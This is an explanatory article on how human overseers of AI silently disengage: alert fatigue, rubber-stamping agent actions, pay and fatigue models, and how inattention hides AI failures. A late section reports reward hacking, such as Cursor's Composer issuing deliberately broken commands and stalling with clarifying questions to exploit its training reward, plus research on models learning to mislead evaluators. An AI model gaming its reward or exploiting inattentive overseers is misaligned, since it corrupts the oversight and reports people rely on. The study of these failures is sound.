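# Silent human disengagement from AI advice and its effect on oversight

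## What disengagement is and why records do not show it

Organisations that use artificial intelligence for consequential work usually assign a person to check it. For example, a doctor reads a program's warning before treating a patient, a police officer confirms a computed risk score, and a programmer approves a command before an AI system runs it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it.

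Human oversight of AI advice presumes that the person is paying attention. A person is disengaged when their response no longer depends on the content of what the AI shows them, though they still click, sign or close the window. Disengagement is silent when no record distinguishes it from considered judgement. This matters for oversight because managers, auditors and regulators mostly see the records and rarely watch the reviewer at work.

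### Three arrangements that depend on attention

In the most familiar arrangement, an AI advises and a person decides. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a program that analyses CT scans of the head for bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability score, and a radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the images and decides what to do. The AI can advise on every case, including the many easy ones.

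In another arrangement, an AI alerts a person only when it detects something, such as a deteriorating patient or a suspicious login, and the person investigates. Much of that work is wasted if the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is low. It can be low even for a fairly accurate detector. Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 have a condition, and that the detector finds 9 of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990. Only 9 of its 108 alerts are real, a positive predictive value of about 8%. People tend to respond less to alerts like these over time. This decline is called alert fatigue when the number, repetition or irrelevance of the alerts causes it.

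In the newest arrangement, a person approves actions proposed by an AI agent, a system that works towards a goal in several steps, such as running commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how this works. The programmer describes a goal in ordinary language and the agent chooses the steps. Before certain operations, such as running a command, changing a file or accessing an outside resource, the software stops until the programmer gives permission. The programmer has to judge what the operation would do and whether it belongs to the task. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

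The same programmer usually also has to check the agent's code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, notes that researchers know little about whether people who review the code carefully look as closely at the actions they approve.

### Dismissal and approval without examination

Disengagement takes two forms. Reflexive dismissal means rejecting AI advice or alerts without examining them, or not opening them at all. Reflexive approval means accepting a recommendation or proposed action without examining it. The same person can do both in one afternoon, even though one looks like too little trust and the other like too much. Which one they do often depends on which button lets the work continue. For example, a doctor closes an alert to make it go away, while a programmer says yes so that an agent will resume.

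The test for either is whether the response would have been different if the content had been different. The answer can be "partly". In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% said they check the named file, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Someone who checks only the file name would catch a request to change the wrong file but miss a destructive command aimed at the right one, while someone who approves by default would miss both.

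Disengagement is separate from whether the advice was correct and whether the person followed it. The table compares the two reflexive forms with two behaviours that observers easily confuse with them. In justified rejection, the person exercises good oversight by rejecting advice that is wrong. Automation bias means following wrong advice because it comes from a machine.

| Behaviour | Was the advice right? | Did the person follow it? | Did the person examine it? |
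|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive dismissal | Right or wrong | No | No |
| Reflexive approval | Right or wrong | Yes | No |
| Justified rejection | Wrong | No | Yes |
| Automation bias | Wrong | Yes | Sometimes |

Automation bias and reflexive approval overlap when a person approves a wrong recommendation without reading it. Automation bias can also affect someone who is fully engaged, such as a radiologist who studies a scan for ten minutes and then abandons her own reading because of a wrong score. Reflexive approval of correct advice does no immediate harm, but it means that nobody would have caught a mistake.

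The field's older terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished "misuse" of automation, or relying on it too much, from "disuse", or neglecting or underusing it. They linked misuse to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse, they wrote, commonly follows from false alarms, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the problem is. The 108 alerts above are an example of how rarity leads to false alarms. The two terms describe how much people rely on a machine, but not how they come to rely on it that much. A person can underuse good advice after thinking hard about it, as often happens in algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

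Where the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance directly. They ask for an estimate, show the advice, ask again, and compute the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110, the weight is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.25, meaning the person moved a quarter of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means no movement and a weight of 1 means full adoption. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. The measure needs a first estimate made before the advice appears, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but rare in a workplace. Even with that estimate, a single weight of 0 doesn't show whether the person considered 140 and found it implausible or never read it.

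### One alert, two doctors, the same row in the log

Suppose an AI program warns that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One doctor reads the warning and sees that a fast heart rate triggered it. She knows that the patient came out of surgery an hour ago, checks the blood results, finds them normal and closes the alert. Another doctor closes it without reading it. In both cases, the log records the patient, the alert, the user, the time and the word "overridden". The patient does not have sepsis, so a later review of outcomes would not show that the second doctor ignored the warning. Requiring doctors to give a reason would be of limited help, since he could pick the first one on the list.

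Totals across many such rows have the same problem. The usual summary is the override rate, the share of alerts or recommendations that people reject or close without following. High override rates are common in hospitals and hard to interpret on their own. If 10 out of 100 alerts are real, a careful doctor closes the 90 false ones and acts on the 10 real ones. A disengaged doctor also acts on 10, but picks them without regard to content, so on average only 1 of them is real. Both doctors have an override rate of 90%, but the disengaged one misses nine sick patients on average.

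The two doctors differ in how much more often they act on real alerts than on false ones. The careful doctor acts on 100% of the real alerts and 0% of the false ones, while the disengaged doctor acts on 10% of each. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong. In those terms, the disengaged doctor detects no signal. But computing the two rates requires knowing which alerts were real, and the log does not contain that information. Even equal rates would not quite prove disengagement, because an attentive doctor would also produce them if the alerts carried too little information to judge.

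The same difficulty arises with approvals. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS writes that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether the officers' judgement was their own. If the system were right 95% of the time, perfectly diligent officers would also agree with it 95% of the time. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its developer, Anthropic, interprets this as a sign of reflexive clicking.

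Counts of caught errors can suggest that submissions are improving when reviewers are actually paying less attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, where AI can increase the number of submissions faster than reviewers can read them. Suppose reviewers receive V items, each with probability p of containing an error, and detect each error with probability d. They then catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). With 1,000 items and an error rate of 5%, there are 50 errors. Attentive reviewers with d = 0.8 catch 40 and miss 10. If their attention slips until d = 0.2, they catch 10 and miss 40. An institution that sees only the caught errors would see the count fall from 40 to 10 and could reasonably conclude that the submissions had improved.

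Software that learns from past decisions can also miss disengagement. Some proposed permission systems use a programmer's earlier approvals to predict which requests to grant automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because their interviewees described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit, fatigue or a need to deliver on time. A third of survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The authors suspect the true share is higher, since respondents were reporting on themselves.

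Some disengagement does leave a trace. A programmer who switches off permission prompts changes a setting, and an auditor can find it. If the software logs when people open its advice, the log can show uptake, the share of cases in which a person consults the advice at all. Logs can also show dwell time, the time between the appearance of an alert or request and the person's response. A reviewer who approves a long command half a second after it appears probably did not read it, though a long delay may only mean that the reviewer stepped away. A seeded error, a known fault placed among real items, tests more directly whether the reviewer catches faults, because the correct answer is already known, which the log does not provide for ordinary items. The EDPS notes that X-ray security screening uses a version of this method, in which software projects images of fictional threats into the stream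 at unpredictable intervals.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union has written human attention into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for listed sensitive uses and AI in certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be in a position to:

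- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

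These requirements mostly concern what overseers are able to do. A person who closes every alert unread is exercising the power to disregard the output, and the log would show regular use of that power. The duty to enable monitoring covers inattention in general terms, but the only psychological failing the article names is over-reliance, in its clause on automation bias. It has no similar clause for reflexive dismissal. Even the automation bias clause may be weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and it examines how hard an awareness requirement is to enforce.

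Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The delay was partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, and most were still under development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Systems on the market before those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

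The EDPS paper is more sceptical than the statute about what a human in the loop achieves. It sets out twelve assumptions that it considers flawed and often too optimistic. Three of these are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing risk on behalf of the people affected. The paper illustrates the assumption about intentions with Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but investigations found that many, working under targets that rewarded volume, processed them without proper review. The EDPS concludes that these employees had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, but that management had given them reasons not to.

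Deployers also assume that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, that the person has the authority to disagree, and that the interface gives them a workable way to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which advisers could formally override. But advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a person formally decides but is influenced by the system's recommendations. It proposes that deployers should presume a system is acting autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

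The remaining assumptions are that human and machine together outperform either alone, that explanations improve oversight, that a human check can make up for a defective system, that systems will meet only the conditions their designers expected, and that they will hand over control when a case is unusual. The EDPS cites an experiment on explanations in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations with simple, easily readable explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

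Nearly all of the paper's cases involve people who went along with a machine too readily. It mentions people who stop reading a machine's warnings only in passing, in remarks on alert fatigue and "unmanaged alert burden". The paper suggests asking overseers, where time allows, to record their own decision before they see the system's. This would help with both problems, and it would give an auditor the first estimate that the weight-on-advice formula needs.

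## Models of why overseers stop attending and what that hides

Overseeing an AI takes time and effort, most of it spent on items where nothing is wrong. In some models of oversight, people stop attending because checking is no longer worth the effort. In others, they keep checking but are too tired to do it well. In both cases, overseers catch fewer of the AI's failures.

### When an alert is worth checking

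Take N cases, of which a share p have the problem that a detector looks for. This share is the base rate. The detector flags a share h of the cases with the problem (its hit rate) and a share f of the others (its false-alarm rate). It therefore raises Nph true alerts and N(1 − p)f false ones, so that

positive predictive value = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The hospital detector that raised 108 alerts to find 9 patients had p = 1%, h = 90% and f = 10%, so 8.3% of its alerts were correct. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most to that percentage.

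| Base rate p | Hit rate h | False-alarm rate f | Positive predictive value | Alerts per real problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8.3% | 12 |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9.2% | 10.9 |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 47.6% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 2 |

Even a perfect hit rate barely raises the share of alerts that are correct, because most alerts come from the 99% of cases without the problem. Cutting false alarms raises that share a great deal, as does moving the same detector to a ward where the condition is ten times as common. Nurses on two wards can therefore have good reason to treat the same software differently.

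Checking an alert pays only if

positive predictive value × benefit of a catch > cost of a check

Suppose a clerk needs 10 minutes to check a flagged invoice, and catching a bad one saves an hour of corrections. If 8.3% of flagged invoices are bad, the average check takes 10 minutes and saves only 5, so the clerk saves time by ignoring the alerts. If 47.6% are bad, the average check saves almost 29 minutes and is well worth making. If the clerk overlooks some of the bad invoices, the savings from checking shrink in proportion.

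The answer also depends on whose gains and losses go into the rule. Missing sepsis can kill a patient, so a hospital may want its doctors to check every alert even if only one in twelve is real. Each check takes minutes that the doctor's other patients need, and the doctor usually gains little personally from catching a case. Ignoring the alerts can then be rational for the doctor but bad for the hospital, though it can be right for both if those minutes would have done more good elsewhere.

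This is a better reason to skip investigating an alert than to skip reading it. Investigating all 108 flagged invoices would take 1,080 minutes and save 540. But if a 15-second glance is enough to rule out 88 of the 99 false alerts, reading everything takes 27 minutes and investigating the remaining 20 takes 200, so the clerk spends 227 minutes to save the same 540. Closing alerts unread makes sense only if they contain too little information for a glance to help, or if even the glances take more time than the catches save.

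Someone who has stopped reading alerts also cannot notice when they improve. If the vendor cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, the share of alerts that are real rises from one in twelve to nearly half, but a clerk who closes them unread will carry on as before.

### Why better AI makes vigilance more expensive

A reviewer who approves an AI's work faces a similar choice, but with no alert to narrow the search. Here p is the share of outputs that the AI gets wrong. The reviewer examines ten items on average for each error if the AI errs on one in ten, and a thousand if it errs on one in a thousand. Each check takes the same time in both cases.

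Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School treat reviewers' inattention as a problem of pay. An employer usually can't see how carefully a reviewer is checking, so it has to pay for results, but careful reviewing hardly changes the results when the AI is nearly always right. Keeping people vigilant therefore requires higher pay as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by limiting its use of AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

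Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, a worker receives the AI's output, which is wrong with probability p, and chooses an effort e from 0 (submit it unread) to 1 (check it completely). Effort costs the worker c(e) and corrects an AI error with probability q(e), so the share of correct submissions is 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the employer pays R for each correct submission, extra effort raises the worker's expected pay at the rate Rpq′(e), where q′(e) is the rate at which effort raises the probability of correction. The worker stops adding effort when this equals c′(e), the rate at which effort's cost rises.

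In the simplest case, with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the worker chooses e = Rp. An employer who wants the worker to correct 80% of the AI's errors must pay R = 0.8/p per correct item, which is 8 if the AI errs on 10% of items, 80 if it errs on 1%, and 800 if it errs on 0.1%. The effort costs the worker only 0.32 per item in all three cases.

Yin and colleagues prove that for any payment linear in accuracy, the expected cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate rules, such as bonuses for overall accuracy or rewards for agreeing with other workers, may slow this growth. But as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of submissions, the expected cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

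The result depends on the assumption that pay never falls below zero. If the employer could fine the worker 0.8/p for each wrong submission, the worker would again choose an effort of 0.8, and the expected fine would stay at 0.16 per item however good the AI became. But when p is 0.1%, a single wrong submission would cost the worker 800, and few employees could pay that or would take the job. The model also leaves out conscience and professional pride, so it doesn't establish the claim in Wharton's summary that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

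Keeping people vigilant costs less if they know where the AI is weak. If the AI errs on 1% of items overall, but all the errors fall in a recognisable 5% of items, the error rate within that group is 20%, and the necessary payment per correct item drops from 80 to 4. Cachon, in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a third skill, beyond reviewing and fixing its output.

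Yin and colleagues propose another solution, rewarding workers for catching seeded errors. The employer makes the AI's output wrong on a random share ρ of items and pays a bonus b for each one the worker corrects. In the simple case, effort becomes e = ρb, which does not depend on p. With 5% seeded errors and a bonus of 16, the worker again chooses 0.8, at an expected cost of 0.64 in bonuses per item, whether the AI errs on a tenth of items or a thousandth. The scheme works only if workers cannot tell seeded errors from ordinary output without checking it, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes.

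A field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua offers some evidence that effort responds to AI quality in this way. As HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* recounts, he asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. Recruiters with better AI spent less time on each application and delegated more to it.

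The simple model can reproduce that reversal. If R = 3, a worker whose AI errs 15% of the time chooses an effort of 0.45 and submits 91.8% correct work. If the AI errs 25% of the time, the worker chooses 0.75 and reaches 93.8%. But at an error rate of 1%, the worker checks almost nothing (an effort of 0.03) and accuracy is 99.0%, the highest of the three. An organisation that cares only about average accuracy might reasonably accept this, but one that relies on the reviewer to catch a rare and very damaging mistake has almost no protection against it.

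The experiment doesn't show that pay was the reason. Recruiters might have relaxed because they trusted the better AI, without weighing up what their effort would earn. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) likewise found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

People respond to the error rate they believe an AI has, which may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how these misperceptions affect whether a more capable AI improves the joint result. In the simple pay model, a worker paid R = 16 chooses an effort of 0.8 if the AI errs on 5% of items and the worker knows it. If the worker thinks the rate is 1%, effort falls to 0.16 and the worker misses 84% of the AI's errors.

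Reduced effort now can also reduce ability later. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues, about how much unaided work people need in order to stay competent. In this model a person gains skill at rate φ from dealing with the AI's failures, which occur at rate π, and loses skill at rate γ when the AI decides. To keep their skill from declining, people must actively engage with at least this share of cases:

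minimum engagement = γ / (φπ + γ)

If φ is ten times γ, the minimum is 50% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 91% when it fails on 1%. For radiology, the paper puts this minimum at more than nine in ten cases read without decisive input from the AI. The paper finds that the minimum rises with reliability even if people also learn by checking correct output, unless checking a correct output teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure.

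### Reviewers who tire

Naito argues that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity, whereas in the pay models a large enough reward always secures attention. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). Naito adds that inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so very accurate output can be harder to verify per item. Having another AI do the checking doesn't remove the limit if a person remains accountable, since someone must then verify that AI's work.

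Fatigue models go further by letting each review make the next one worse. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, study software that decides, for each image, whether an AI or a human expert should classify it. Earlier methods of this kind, known as learning to defer, usually assumed that the expert's accuracy never changes. In the new system, FALCON, accuracy depends on n, the number of images that the expert has already classified. It first rises as the expert warms up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

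accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp[k(n − m)])

Here m is the midpoint of the decline and k sets its steepness. Over a session of 200 images, one example curve starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 images, falls to 85% at the 75th and levels off at 70%. In the model, only images sent to the expert cause fatigue, every such image is equally tiring, and the expert starts each session fresh.

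FALCON learns to use the expert's early, accurate judgements where they help most. In tests on photographs of everyday objects, Zhang and colleagues scored each method by its average accuracy over all possible divisions of work between human and AI. With an expert who hardly tired, FALCON scored 79.6 and the best older method 78.8. With an expert who tired rapidly, the scores were 72.4 and 67.4. Sharing the work beat both the human alone and the AI alone when the expert tired at an ordinary or rapid rate, but it was no better than giving it all to one of them when the expert hardly tired.

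The experts in these tests were all simulated. To model their fatigue more realistically, the researchers took a curve from a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. They applied it to images of colon tissue, and FALCON again did best.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to the approval of an AI agent's actions. He labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge, as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A guard program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. If the reviewer were perfect, sending everything would be safest. Turan instead assumes that a reviewer who has handled ℓ actions catches a dangerous one with probability

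r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th action, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions, but also more safe ones, which use up attention before the next dangerous one arrives.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
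|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as the guard sends more actions to human review. Turan says that this shape results from the fatigue he assumed and that it has not been measured in people. If the 0.02 in his formula were zero, the reviewer would never tire and the inverted U would disappear. The percentages also depend on a weak guard, a small set of difficult actions and one person's labels. The model does show that sending more actions to a human is safe only if the human keeps performing well, and that the safest amount depends on a fatigue curve that an organisation would have to measure.

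### How inattention hides failures

Whatever makes people stop looking, it changes the figures that an organisation uses to judge its AI. As with the patent and journal reviewers whose catches fell from 40 to 10, people who pay less attention report fewer failures. Separating how much they examine from how well they examine it gives

reported failures = true failures × share examined × chance of detection

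Suppose an AI processes 10,000 items and gets 200 wrong, and a reviewer who examines a wrong item spots the error 70% of the time. If reviewers examine 80% of the items, they report 112 errors, but if they examine 20%, they report only 28. The AI's apparent error rate falls from 1.12% to 0.28% even though the AI hasn't changed.

| True failures | Share examined | Chance of detection | Reported failures |
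|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 70% | 112 |
| 200 | 20% | 70% | 28 |
| 50 | 80% | 70% | 28 |
| 400 | 20% | 70% | 56 |

The third row gives the same 28 reports for an AI that really has become four times as reliable. An AI that has become less reliable can even appear to have improved. In the last row, the AI makes twice as many mistakes as at the start, but the number of reports has halved.

An auditor who knew the other two quantities could calculate the total from the count, since 28 / (0.2 × 0.7) = 200. This assumes that the reviewers examined a random fifth. If they looked mainly at items that seemed odd, the count would underrepresent failures that look ordinary, which most need a careful reader. Reviewers may also take the low count as evidence that the AI is reliable, which under the pay model gives them a reason to examine even less.

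Reflexive dismissal hides problems differently, because advice that people ignore has no effect on outcomes. Suppose that following an AI's advice would raise the recovery rate from 60% to 70%. If doctors follow it for 30% of patients and ignore it for the rest, the rate rises only to 63%. A hospital that measures this 3-point benefit might cancel a system that would have provided a 10-point benefit if doctors had always followed it. A trial would also need about eleven times as many patients to detect the smaller effect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

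Low uptake also hides the effect of harmful advice. If following the AI's advice for every patient would cut recovery by 10 points, at 30% uptake it would cut recovery by only 3 points, which a small pilot could easily miss. If staff ignored all the advice, an excellent system and a dangerous one would produce identical outcomes. The harm grows when managers take the uneventful pilot as evidence of safety and require staff to follow the advice. Among 10,000 patients, a 10-point harm means 300 fewer recoveries at 30% uptake and 900 fewer at 90%.

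Logs of whether people used the AI's advice would help distinguish a weak AI from one that people ignored, but a disappointing result doesn't necessarily mean people ignored the advice. In a study of several hundred radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators, described by Wharton, access to a strong AI made no difference on average, even though the radiologists' assessments shifted towards its predictions.

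Inattention also weakens safety arguments that rely on several layers of checking. Suppose an automatic check misses 10% of faults and a person catches 70% of those that remain. Of 1,000 faults, the automatic check stops 900 and the person stops 70, so 30 (3%) get through. If the person examines only a fifth of the items, they catch 14 of the 100 faults that the automatic check missed, and 86 (8.6%) get through. That is almost three times the 3% still given in the design document.

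The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the person's 70% detection rate as independent of the automatic check. The faults that software misses may also be hard for people to find. Engineers who count on the human layer may also accept a looser automatic check. If the automatic check misses 20% of faults and the person still examines only a fifth of the items, 17.2% of faults get through.

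*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the checking of payments in SNAP, the main food-assistance programme in the United States. In its combined design, an AI flags suspected errors for a person to correct, and only unflagged cases can go on to ordinary review. That review may catch an error the AI misses, but not one that the AI flags and the person fails to correct. When the simulated AI detected 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 25 jurisdictions reached the programme's accuracy target, compared with 24 when people were less successful at correcting flagged errors. The difference is small, but it shows how a flag can make an error less likely to be fixed if it takes the case away from a reviewer who would have checked it.

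### When approvals become training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that inattention could change an AI system itself, as well as what people know about it. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they evaluate deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired overseer may accept any fluent explanation of a plan, whereas an alert one examines the plan and might withhold approval. If developers count approvals from both as success, training favours confident summaries, simplified plans and less friction. Such output is easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals is less informative.

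Inattentive reviewers bias the reward only if they still react to something in the output. A fully disengaged reviewer who approves everything gives good and bad work the same reward, which adds no preference for either. Reviewers who skim do bias the reward, because they respond to length, tone and polish.

Suppose reviewers judge two outputs, one correct but complicated and the other wrong but smooth. Careful reviewers always approve the correct output and approve the wrong one 10% of the time, while skimmers approve the correct one 60% of the time and the wrong one 90% of the time. If a fifth of reviewers skim, the correct output is approved in 92% of cases and the wrong one in 26%. If four-fifths skim, the figures are 68% and 74%, so training rewards the wrong output. With these numbers, the reversal happens once more than three-quarters of reviewers skim. Below that point, skimming weakens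 the training signal, but it still favors the correct output.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not test it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the training method known as RLHF, had already raised a broader worry that the method rewards misleading behaviour whenever such behaviour can trick people into giving positive feedback. The survey also cites work in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, so attention alone wouldn't remove the problem.

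*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, part of which comes close to training on careless approval. In a pilot, people judging whether a program was correct typically wrote only two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. Students who had 10 minutes to judge each program approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the model was trained than before, though correctness had barely improved. Their rate of approving wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. In a separate task, where people had 3 minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, the rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1 points.

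These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims, though they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Even if the original results had held up, they would apply to evaluators working against the clock for bonuses, not to evaluators who had stopped caring about the content.

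Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its code-completion feature on user approval, measured by whether programmers accept its suggestions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source setup that records an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection if the user doesn't press it within 10 seconds. Someone who accepts a suggestion without reading it sends the same signal as someone who has checked every line, and someone who looks away for 10 seconds is recorded as rejecting it.

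Cursor now also trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, and that the model learned to exploit the reward in two ways. It deliberately issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training software discarded those examples. It also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor found and fixed both problems. Neither depended on an inattentive user, so the cases show that models can exploit this kind of training, but not that careless approval causes them to.

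Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes cheating harder to get away with, because users who need working code are less likely to let faulty code pass than a benchmark is. This is a fair argument when failures are obvious, as when a program crashes, but it is weaker when someone has to read the work to find the fault. Cursor's measures of improvement included a 2.28% rise in edits that stayed in the code and a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. Better edits would produce both changes, but so would users reading less, because people don't remove or complain about faults they haven't seen.

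A direct test would be to train copies of the same model, some on approvals from attentive reviewers and others on approvals from inattentive ones, and have independent experts compare the models' errors. None of these studies did that. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers track whether the output of an agent already in use becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. They also suggest using approvals for training only after auditing them against an independent measure of how well people were overseeing the system.

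## Experiments on trust after a visible error

In the pay models, people check an AI less when they believe it rarely errs. Seeing it err can make people neglect it in a different way, by rejecting its advice even though that advice is better than their own judgement. Psychologists study this by showing people a machine's mistakes and then measuring how much they still rely on it.

### The experiments that named algorithm aversion

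*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a person's forecasts and a statistical model's. In three, participants played admissions officers at a business school. They and the model used the same eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how the applicant ranked among classmates on a measure of later success. In the other two, participants estimated a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers.

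The researchers randomly divided the 361 participants in the first admissions experiment into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate each was, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then learned that they would earn $1 for each of ten new forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth. They had to choose either their own forecasts or the model's for all ten, which matters because people accept an imperfect model more readily when they can adjust its forecasts.

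The model was more accurate in all five experiments. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Even so, people who had seen the model perform were significantly less likely to choose it in all four experiments that tested this.

The paper plots the share of people who chose the model but doesn't give the figures. Its test statistics do set an upper limit on the gap between groups. In the first admissions experiment, people who had seen both sets of forecasts chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen the model perform, by at most about 41 percentage points. The limits were about 13 and 16 points in the two airline experiments, and 24 points when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. The true gaps are close to these limits unless nearly everyone in an experiment made the same choice.

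Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Among these people alone, the drop was still significant in every experiment except the smaller of the two airline experiments, so in three of the four. The researchers ran the larger airline experiment, with 1,036 participants, as a direct replication of the smaller one because some of their earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

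Participants saw the model make frequent errors. In the first experiment, its ten paid forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, so fewer than a fifth of them were within 5 percentiles. Participants' own forecasts would have earned $1.38. The table compares these success rates with each group's estimates.

| What the group had seen | Estimated share of the model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | Estimated share of their own |
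|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Their own forecasts | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| The model's forecasts | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| *Actual share* | *17.8%* | *13.8%* |

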